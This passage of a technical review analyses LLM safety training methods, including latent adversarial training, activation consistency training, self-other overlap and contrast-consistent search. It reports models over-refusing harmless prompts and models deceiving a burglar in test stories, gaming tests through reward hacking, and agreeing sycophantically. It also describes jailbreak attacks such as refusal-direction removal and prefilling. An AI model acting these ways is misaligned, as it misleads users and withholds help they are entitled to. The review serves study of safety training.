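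Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of the singular values. The results on real models are mixed. On Llama 2, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Llama 3.1, the BEAST attack's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.0%, and the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, so we can't attribute the differences to the penalty alone. Neither attack success nor answer quality shows whether the embeddings grew.

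### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request does very well on the losses for harmful requests, so only the loss on harmless conversations discourages blanket refusal. That loss seemed to be enough in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, where their LAT version of Llama 2 complied with 96.2% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, compared with 97.6% for the original.

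By contrast, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Personality Alignment* that LAT lowered Llama 2's score on benign prompts from 0.78 to 0.13 and its MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 1.9. Its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 43.8%, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model can do well on it and still refuse nearly everything a user asks. Llama 3's score on benign prompts fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, but its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 75.4% to 45.8%.

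It is unclear why the two groups' results for Llama 2 differ so much. The LAT baseline in the newer tests used a long system prompt about avoiding harmful content, which may have encouraged refusals. The weaker loss on harmless data may also explain why Llama 2 suffered more than Llama 3.

If ε is large enough, a perturbation can turn a harmful request's activation into a harmless one's. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (20, 1) and a similar harmless request has (20, −1). A perturbation of (0, −2) turns the first into the second, and the model cannot both refuse and answer from the same activation. It can lower the adversarial loss by refusing both requests or by moving the two activations more than 2 apart. It might separate them by distinguishing the requests more clearly, but uniform norm growth would also separate them.

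Nobody knows in advance which perturbation size ε is too large. Casper and colleagues say that ε is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values.

### Defeating a weak search

The outer step trains against the perturbation the inner search finds, which may be far from the worst one within the bound. If the model changes so that its gradients no longer lead the search to harmful perturbations, the loss falls even though those perturbations still exist. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training with few inner steps produces highly irregular loss surfaces and models that stronger attacks readily break.

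Norm growth also weakens the search. When an activation becomes ten times as long, normalisation makes the gradient with respect to δ about ten times smaller. If the search moves δ by a fixed multiple of the gradient, each step is ten times shorter and each unit of movement has a tenth of the effect, so the first step raises the loss by only about a hundredth as much. FreeLB divides the gradient by its own length, which keeps the steps the same size, so the first step raises the loss by about a tenth as much.

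Text attacks are a partial check here too. GCG follows gradients, so a model with misleading gradients might resist it without being safe. PAIR and prefilling don't use gradients, and LAT reduced the success of both on Llama 3, so misleading gradients cannot fully explain the model's resistance. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke the model by hand, with a prompt that began as a history question. A more direct test would repeat the inner search on the finished model with many more steps, several starting points and layers that training did not perturb.

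### The refusal direction in Llama 2

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how untargeted LAT affects a model's internal representation of refusal. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed the difference between the two activations at layer 14 and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each direction.

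They also attacked each model by removing its refusal direction. If r is the average difference, scaled to length one, the attack replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

at all layers and tokens. The last column of the table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests after the removal of its own direction.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component (%) | Second component (%) | Still refuses (%) |
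|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

LAT therefore concentrated about 74% of the variation in two directions, compared with 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions. The result resembles a mild dimensional collapse, though only in the differences between harmful and harmless instructions. (Like effective rank, these shares reveal nothing about norm growth.)

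The concentration seems to have done more harm than good against this attack. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective for attacking all three models. The LAT model resisted directions taken from the original model somewhat better, but an attacker with access to its activations can compute a direction from the LAT model itself. After the attack, the LAT model's refusal rate was clearly lower than that of the model trained with embedding perturbations, but its difference from the original model was within the margin of error.

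It is also unclear whether concentration caused the vulnerability. Most of the increase was in the second component. Removing one direction should leave a second, perpendicular one intact, unless the average difference combines the two. The experiments cover one model and one kind of attack.

### Personality statements instead of harmful requests

Le, Williams-King and colleagues propose Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which applies LAT to 66 statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 statements about traits such as cooperation and following rules, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and sycophancy. The inner search looks for perturbations that reverse these answers. Training takes 5–10 minutes and uses no harmful requests, whereas their LAT baseline took 45–90 minutes and used 150,000 benign and 4,500 harmful examples. TAP, in the table below, is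 another attack that searches for effective prompts.

| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | TAP success (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27 | 25 | 26 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 0 | 2 | 6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, LPA | 0 | 3 | 6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 40 | 15 | 21 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LAT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, LPA | 34 | 11 | 20 | 24.3 |

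On Llama 3, LPA resisted these attacks about as well as LAT and kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability. On Llama 2, it kept that ability but hardly improved robustness. The claim that LPA loses at most 0.9% of utility seems too strong, since Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.9 to 7.3.

The LPA loss is underdetermined because it doesn't include harmful requests. A model could give the right answers to all 66 statements under any perturbation and still help with such requests. To test whether the content of the statements matters, Le, Williams-King and colleagues reversed the target answers. TAP's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 26% for the original model to 38%, which suggests that the content does matter. GCG's success rate still fell from 27% to 20%, so part of the benefit may come from the perturbations themselves.

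Excessive refusal still occurs with LPA, even though LPA does not train refusals directly. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate was 99.6% with LAT and 97.3% with LPA.

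## Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls a model's activations on a prompt with a misleading cue towards the original model's activations on the same prompt without the cue. The cue might be a jailbreak wrapper or a user's mistaken opinion. Latent adversarial training searches for perturbations that provoke bad behaviour, whereas ACT starts from a known one, the change in activations that the cue causes.

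The frozen reference rules out a constant output as a solution. ACT works fairly well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but the loss has nothing to correct when the misleading text comes after the tokens it compares. If the model already behaves badly on the clean prompt, ACT trains it towards a bad target.

### The loss and its frozen side

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Each training example is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt might be a multiple-choice question, and the wrapped prompt the same question after a remark that the user likes one of the wrong answers. Let h(p, t, l; θ) be the residual stream on prompt p at token t and layer l, computed with weights θ. The loss is

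L = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l; θ) − sg[h(clean, t, l; θ₀)]‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the weights before training and sg for the stop-gradient. The loss applies only to the prompt, so training needs no example answers.

The one-weight encoder f(x) = wx shows why the fixed weights θ₀ matter. Suppose the cue changes the input from x to x + d. If both sides use the current weight, the loss is again w²d², which is zero at w = 0. If the clean side keeps its original weight of 1, the loss is

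(w(x + d) − x)².

For the inputs 2 and 5 with d = 0.1, the average loss is now 14.5 at w = 0 and 0.01 at w = 1. The best weight is about 0.98, so training barely shrinks the representation.

The same holds for vectors. The best constant output is the average of the clean activations, and its loss equals the total variance of those activations across prompts. The squared distance also penalises changes in length, so increasing the norm doesn't lower the loss either.

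Since θ₀ never changes, the stop-gradient is redundant in this formula. It would matter if the clean side used the current weights, but it would not be enough to prevent collapse, because SimSiam collapsed without its predictor even with the stop-gradient in place. The same choice between a fixed and a moving reference arises in other methods that match activations on paired prompts, such as self-other overlap.

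### What perfect matching would achieve

Before training with this loss, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They used activation patching, recording the model's activations on the clean prompt and copying them in at every layer and token position while it processed the wrapped prompt. They then let the model answer without further changes.

With patching, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. The 86% is probably close to the maximum. The model answers 61% of the unmodified questions correctly, so if its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick each wrong option 13% of the time even without a suggestion from the user.

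Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. Answer tokens can then still read the cue from earlier layers, which is a good reason to apply the loss at every layer.

ACT helped less than patching did. It raised the same model's rate to 64%, about two-fifths of the possible gain, and lowered its accuracy on the unmodified questions from 61.0% to 58.6%. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, which may limit how closely the model can reproduce its clean activations. When they trained only the second half of the layers, the rate was 60%.

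### Which tokens to match

In early experiments, matching all token positions made training diverge, so Irpan and colleagues apply the loss only to the longest suffix that the wrapped prompt and its clean version share. They don't explain the divergence, but the wrapped prompt is longer, so some of its tokens have no natural counterpart in the clean one. If the user's opinion comes before the question, the shared suffix contains the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the suffix may contain only the tokens that mark the end of the prompt. ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks.

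Because of this restriction, the model can reach zero loss and still answer the two prompts differently. At zero loss, the last token of the wrapped prompt has the same activations as in the clean prompt, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the first token of its answer. Later tokens are generated from positions that the loss does not cover and that can attend directly to the wrapper. This may be one reason ACT does better on multiple-choice sycophancy than on jailbreaks, where the model has to stay safe throughout a long answer.

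### Training activations or outputs

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with an older method that works on outputs, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). In BCT, the model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. For the jailbreak experiments, they kept only requests that the original model refused when clean but answered when wrapped, so the reference behaviour was always safe.

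The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy, original (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) | Attack success, original (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
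| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

The two methods are about equally good against sycophancy, but BCT is much better against jailbreaks. Part of that advantage comes from refusing more often in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98.1% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. It answered 95.2% after ACT and only 73.1% after BCT. Greater caution can't explain everything, though. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut attack success to 3.5%, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell only from 93.3% to 90.5%. (These shares come from about 105 prompts, so small differences mean little.)

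The two methods also change the model in different ways. BCT on Gemma 3 4B increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can evidently answer consistently without consistent activations, so ACT's constraint is stricter than the behaviour requires. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradient was much larger.

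Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They measured bias as how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when a cue suggests it. Averaged over five models, ACT reduced bias on MMLU questions to 3% of its original level, while BCT left it at 95%. BCT also had almost no effect on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had tuned the learning rate separately for each method, whereas these experiments used small LoRA adapters, so BCT may just have needed more training. It seems too early to say which level is better in general. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) adds another failure that consistency training might fix, which is leaving out safety warnings.

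### Matching MLPs and attention

Gautam and colleagues also apply the idea to other parts of the transformer. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the hidden activations inside each MLP. Its loss is the average of 1 − cos(m′, m), where m′ is an activation on the wrapped prompt and m is the reference for the same token. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head divides its attention among tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In both methods, the references come from the original model, with the adapters switched off, and training changes only the attention weights.

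The choice of distance made a large difference to MLPCT. On Gemma 3 4B, MLPCT reduced bias by 87% with cosine distance, 69% with mean squared error, and only 33% with mean squared error on normalised vectors. Gautam and colleagues suggest that normalisation destroys useful differences in magnitude between active and inactive features.

This explanation can't be right if normalising means scaling each vector to length one. For vectors of length one with d coordinates,

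mean squared error = (2/d) · (1 − cos(m′, m)).

The loss is then the cosine loss multiplied by a constant. It has the same solutions and its gradient points in the same direction, so any missing magnitude information would be missing from both. But d is in the thousands for an MLP, which makes the gradient thousands of times smaller. Optimisers such as Adam normally compensate for the scale of a loss, but less well when gradients become tiny, so the poor result may come from a nearly flat loss rather than a worse target.

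Despite their different targets, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT changed Gemma 3 4B in similar ways. Gautam and colleagues averaged the shift each method caused in the model's activations. In the middle layers, the shifts from these three methods had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another, but close to zero with the shift from BCT. Copying a single layer-26 activation from the ACT model into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that the original got wrong and the ACT model got right. The correction therefore seems fairly concentrated, though these experiments covered only sycophancy in one small model.

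### Removing personas

A test on personas shows how consistency training can remove the behaviour it targets but also do damage. Gautam and colleagues gave a Gemma model prompts containing up to 32 biographical facts about a person, each innocuous by itself. With 32 facts, the original model usually adopted the person's identity, and if the person was someone like Hitler, it often gave harmful answers too. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values.

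All four methods used only facts about Hitler as training data. The table gives averages over 24 harmful and 20 benign personas, most of which were not in that data.

| Training | Adopts harmful persona (%) | Alignment, harmful personas | Adopts benign persona (%) | Alignment, benign personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93 | 11 | 97 | 90 |
| ACT | 39 | 69 | 49 | 96 |
| AttCT | 49 | 49 | 52 | 98 |
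| MLPCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| BCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona, but cut its alignment score on benign personas from 90 to 60. On persona adoption alone, it would look as good as BCT. Gautam and colleagues conclude that MLPCT suppresses too much and leaves the model unable to engage constructively with biographical facts.

Oddly, though, all 20 benign personas scored exactly 60 after MLPCT, and every harmful one scored exactly 100. A model that ignored the facts would answer similarly in both groups. The alignment test has only two questions, so a single stock answer that the judge scored low could account for much of the drop.

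### When the loss has nothing to correct

In a transformer language model, a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. The activations at a token therefore depend only on that token and those before it. Suppose the clean text consists of the tokens x₁, …, xₙ and the wrapped text adds y₁, …, yₖ at the end. Then

h(wrapped, t, l; θ₀) = h(clean, t, l; θ₀) for every layer l and every t ≤ n.

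If the loss compares only the tokens in a shared prefix, both the loss and its gradient are zero before training begins. This loss is vacuous. Its minimum is at the original weights, so it can only penalize changes to the model, however strongly the added text affects the answer. The same argument applies to attention weights and MLP activations, and it explains why ACT needs a shared suffix.

Prefilling attacks have exactly this structure, because the attacker's text comes after the whole prompt. Gautam and colleagues measured how much a prefill increased compliance with harmful requests:

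| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Gemma 3 27B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
| AttCT | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |
| MLPCT and BCT together | 0 | 0 |

BCT works because its loss applies to the prefill itself. The loss trains the model to give, at every position in the prefill, the same probabilities that the original model gives for the first word after the clean prompt. In effect, the trained model can begin its usual refusal at any point. Gautam and colleagues added a small loss on examples of refusals to keep the outputs from collapsing into uniform compliance. MLPCT alone damaged the model, and adding it to BCT gave no further protection.

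An exactly vacuous loss should leave the model unchanged, so ACT's result on Gemma is surprising. ACT also lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. Rounding error is a possible cause, because the two passes may differ in their last digits. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so it can turn even tiny random gradients into steps of normal size. If rounding is the cause, training on a vacuous loss could harm a model in practice.

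### A wider window

Comparing more tokens can make the loss nonzero without giving it a sensible target. Gautam and colleagues encountered this with a failure they call frustration. When a user repeatedly rejects a Gemma model's answers, the model increasingly writes text that resembles distress. The original question comes before the rejections, so they cannot affect its activations, and matching activations on the question alone would again be trivial.

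Gautam and colleagues therefore widened the comparison to include the model's latest answer and the user's latest rejection. But the clean prompt contains only the question, so most of this wider window has no counterpart in it. They describe the target as underdetermined, because many configurations of activations satisfy the loss and none corresponds specifically to a calm reply.

After 20 rejections on open-ended requests, the original model's replies were highly frustrated 62.4% of the time. The rate rose to 89.6% with ACT, 84.8% with AttCT and 88.8% with MLPCT, but fell to zero with BCT, which trains on calm replies directly. Fine-tuning on unrelated instructions also raised the rate, to 78.4%, so the consistency losses may have caused only part of the increase.

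### Consistent but misaligned

Even with well-matched tokens, consistency does not determine which behaviour the model should learn. A model that always agrees with the user is as consistent as one that never does. ACT's frozen reference makes the target whatever the original model does on the clean prompt, so training helps only if that behaviour is good.

Africa and Mani (2026) studied this problem in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They used 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

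- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the known tests without solving the task.
- Emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow topic, here risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.

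They then applied seven consistency methods. In five of them, the model generates its own training answers. Depending on the method, it picks the most confident of several answers, uses a ranking model to choose between answers from different decoding procedures, keeps answers that agree across formats, revises a draft, or attaches its own score to each answer. The other two methods are ACT and BCT.

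| Failure | Runs with a decrease, all methods (%) | Average change with ACT (points) | Average change with BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment but amplified sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy under ACT seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues' results. Africa and Mani point out that those experiments began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly not sycophantic, whereas their own models often produced the bad behaviour on clean prompts too.

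This may be right for the methods that generate training answers, but it fits ACT less well. In Africa and Mani's example of a clean sycophancy prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so it is hard to see how training on the clean activations could make a model more agreeable.

Another possible explanation is that ACT and BCT damaged the models' general abilities. MMLU accuracy averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model this impaired may be unable to correct a user's arithmetic or hack a reward, so the large effects of ACT and BCT are hard to interpret. These accuracies are uncertain, because the paper's averages by method and by base model conflict. For the same 482 runs of the other five methods, each method averages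 about 52%, but the base models average only 25% to 42%.

Africa and Mani describe ACT as running the model on the clean prompt at every training step, with gradients blocked, but do not mention restoring the original weights for this pass. If they used the current weights, the target could drift during training, and the loss would again allow a constant output.

### A condition for selection to amplify misalignment

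Africa and Mani prove when choosing among several candidate answers makes misalignment more common. The model draws k independent answers to a prompt, and the method keeps the one with the highest score (for example, the model's confidence). Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never decreases as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and its probability of being misaligned never falls as k grows. If η never increases, the reverse holds.

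The probability that the chosen answer is misaligned is the average of η at the highest of k scores, which tends to be larger than a single score. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(s) = 0.2 + 0.2s. The highest of k scores averages k/(k + 1), so the misalignment rate is 30% with one candidate, 36% with four and about 39% with sixteen. If η is constant, selection doesn't change the misalignment rate.

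### Evidence for distribution shift

In most of Africa and Mani's measurements, η varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. For reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing among candidates could therefore shift the rate by only about five points, even with unlimited candidates.

They conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the answers used for training differ as a group from those the model would normally give, even when the method doesn't choose between candidates. This shift could suppress one failure and reinforce another. In an invented example, a model hacks rewards in 60% of its answers, using six different tricks equally often, and gives the same honest answer in the other 40%. Its single most likely answer is honest, so training on that answer suppresses hacking. If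 the model instead uses one stock phrase of agreement 60% of the time, training on its most likely answer makes it more sycophantic.

Several experiments support the role of distribution shift in reward hacking. With Llama 3.1 8B, using a single candidate, and hence no selection, worked about as well as using more. When the model scored its own answers, one candidate reduced reward hacking by 22% and eight candidates did not reduce it at all. The source of the answers mattered more. Replacing half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased the reduction from 19.5% to 39.0%, whereas using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model decreased it from 24.9% to 2.4%. (These seem to be relative changes, since the stated starting rate was only 22.8%.)

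Africa and Mani also trained models on their own single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, rates similar to those of many consistency methods. But choosing among answers from different decoding procedures reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, compared with 7.1 for this baseline. The method of producing or choosing answers can therefore still matter.

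Selection may matter more for sycophancy. The baseline lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 baseline runs, and only one method was significantly worse than the baseline in direct comparisons. Results with an external reward model were similar, and sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs.

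Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and entrenches stable behaviour. To support this, they compared the training answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where most answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. However, a difference between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a behaviour is within either model.

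The results also varied with model size and earlier training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that generate training answers increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, perhaps because larger models hack more coherently. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned one. The evidence for distribution shift comes mostly from ruling out selection. Africa and Mani define the shift as the average KL divergence between the training answers and the model's usual answers, but they do not show that a larger shift produces a larger change in behaviour.

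## Self-other overlap and contrast-consistent search

Activation consistency training compares a model's activations with those of a frozen copy. Two methods aimed at honesty also compare pairs of prompts, but without a frozen copy. Self-other overlap fine-tuning makes a model's activations on prompts about itself more like its activations on prompts about someone else, in the hope of making it less deceptive. Contrast-consistent search leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe to identify which statements the model treats as true.

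Both methods have an obvious trivial solution. For language models, the self-other overlap loss has no term to prevent it, and training just stops well short of the minimum. Contrast-consistent search has a term that removes its trivial solution, but its loss is still underdetermined, and the probe often finds a feature other than truth.

### The self-other overlap loss

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy. Extraordinarily altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. To increase a similar overlap in language models, Carauleanu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts about a planned theft. In one prompt the model is the thief and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other Bob is the thief and the model has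 to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is

L = (1/d) · ‖a(self) − a(other)‖²,

where a is the output of the attention part of one layer and d is its number of coordinates. Both activations come from the model in training, so both can move. Low-rank adapters change which tokens the attention reads and what it copies from them.

Suppose a(self) = (4, 1) and a(other) = (4, −1), so only the second coordinate indicates whose plan it is. The loss is 2. Setting the second coordinate to zero in both vectors reduces the loss to 0, but the attention output then no longer distinguishes the model from Bob. Halving the original vectors instead reduces the loss to 0.5 without changing what they encode. An output of zero on every prompt also gives a loss of 0.

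Using frozen activations for the self prompts would rule out shrinking and constant outputs, as it does in activation consistency training. But a perfect match would still erase the distinction between self and other, because the loss measures that distinction. The damage would be limited, since the loss covers only one attention output and other layers can still carry the distinction. Even so, the method depends on reducing the loss only partway.

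### Deceptive answers before and after

The main test is a story in which the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and the other an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and Carauleanu and colleagues count the answer as deceptive if the model points him to the cheap one. They trained each model with five random seeds and tested each trained version on 250 variations of the story, with objects and rooms that did not appear in training.

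| Model | Deceptive answers, before (%) | After (%) | MT-Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 17.3 | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 9.4 | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 2.7 | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Training had a much larger effect than asking the models to be honest, which changed almost nothing. The two larger models lost 0.4 to 0.5 points on MT-Bench, a small drop but larger than the one circuit breakers caused in other models. Mistral's starting rate seems to depend on details of the test, because the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

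The effect carried over well to stories with a different name, goal or wording. In a story about a treasure hunt, the larger models' deception rates fell from about 100% to zero, but Mistral's stayed at 99.7%. In a story about escaping from a room, Mistral still deceived 59.2% of the time.

These results don't show that the models became honest in general. In the burglar story, the honest answer is always the room with the expensive object. A model that learned to always name that room, whatever Bob wanted, would have a deception rate of zero. Stories in which the honest answer is sometimes the cheap object's room would help rule this out.

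### Whether the distinction survived

Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. The model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to identify where Bob thinks the object is. All three models scored 100% before training. Afterwards, Mistral and Gemma still scored 100% and CalmeRys scored 95.2%, so the distinction had not collapsed.

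The test covers beliefs, but the training prompts concern goals. A common objection to self-other overlap is that a useful assistant has to distinguish other people's wants from its own. If someone asks for coffee, the assistant should bring it to that person, not get one for itself. A test with conflicting wants would address this objection better than one with conflicting beliefs.

It is also unclear how much the overlap increased. Across the MLP layers, the mean squared difference between self and other activations fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. Shortening all activations by 15% in Mistral and 27% in CalmeRys would have produced the same reductions, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether overlap increased or the activations only shrank. In Gemma, the difference did not change, although deception fell by more than 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues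 then measured Gemma's attention layers instead, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

They acknowledge that a model could respond incoherently to the training pairs, and suggest that pressure to perform well might prevent this. But their loss for language models has no term that applies such pressure, though they expect larger experiments to add one that preserves capabilities. No independent replication seems to have been published.

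### A small world where ignoring others is enough

Carauleanu and colleagues did include a capability term in a second experiment, with simulated agents. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't know, so it follows the blue one. Training first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. Fine-tuning kept this reward but added the loss

MSE(a(self), a(other)) + MSE(v, v₀).

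Here a(self) comes from an observation without the red agent in range, and a(other) comes from the same observation with the red agent added. The second term keeps the blue agent's velocity v close to v₀, the velocity of the original deceptive agent. After fine-tuning, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

The capability term rules out a constant output, because the blue agent still has to move in different directions in different situations. If both terms reach zero on the observations without the red agent, the blue agent moves as the original did when alone, even when the red agent is near. It ignores the red agent, so it can't lure it anywhere. Erasing the distinction is a good solution in this environment because the blue agent can reach the goal without any information about the red one, but most tasks for a language model do require information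 about others.

### Two terms for a truth probe

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022, which addresses a different part of the honesty problem. If a probe could identify from a model's activations which statements the model treats as true, developers could compare those statements with the model's outputs. A probe trained on human labels may not work for questions that people cannot answer, so CCS trains its probe without labels.

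It starts with contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Let φ⁺ and φ⁻ be the model's activations on the two versions. CCS first scales the φ⁺ vectors across the dataset to have mean zero and standard deviation one in each coordinate, and does the same separately for the φ⁻ vectors. Otherwise the probe could simply detect whether the text ends in "Yes". The probe then computes a number between 0 and 1,

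p = σ(θ·φ + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, θ is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the outputs on the two versions, the loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the contrast-consistent search loss requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. Answering 0.5 to everything satisfies this, so a second term, the confidence term, requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero and penalizes the constant answer with a loss of 0.25. Setting p⁺ = p⁻ = 0 trivially satisfies the confidence term, but the first term is then 1.

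No other constant does much better. For a constant k, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which has a minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4. A probe that outputs 1 for one statement in a pair and 0 for the other has zero loss, so the two terms together rule out complete collapse.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not favour truth over anything else. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

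p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. CCS classifies a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives h(q). The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its output depends only on the number of letters.

The confidence term forces the probe to answer differently on the two versions of each question, but it does not restrict which questions get a yes.

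A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for outputs in between. It uses a slightly changed confidence term,

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Take any trained probe and any classification of the questions. Wherever the probe disagrees with that classification, replace p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). Each term was 0.01 before the change and is 0.01 after it, but the answer has flipped from yes to no.

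The theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may not be able to represent an arbitrary feature. Even if the probe can represent the feature, training may not find it. The solution CCS finds depends on the activations.

### Why prominent features win

We can see what attracts the probe by starting from the trivial solution. With θ = 0 and b = 0, every output is 0.5. Now move θ a small distance ε along some direction u of length one. The first term of the original loss barely changes, and the average of the second changes by about

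−(ε/8) · average of |u·(φ⁺ − φ⁻)|.

This is negative for any direction in which the two versions differ, so training does not get stuck at 0.5. But the loss falls fastest in the direction where they differ most. If they differ by 6 along a distracting feature and by 2 along truth, the loss initially falls three times as fast along the distracting feature. Real training starts from random weights, so this is only a rough guide.

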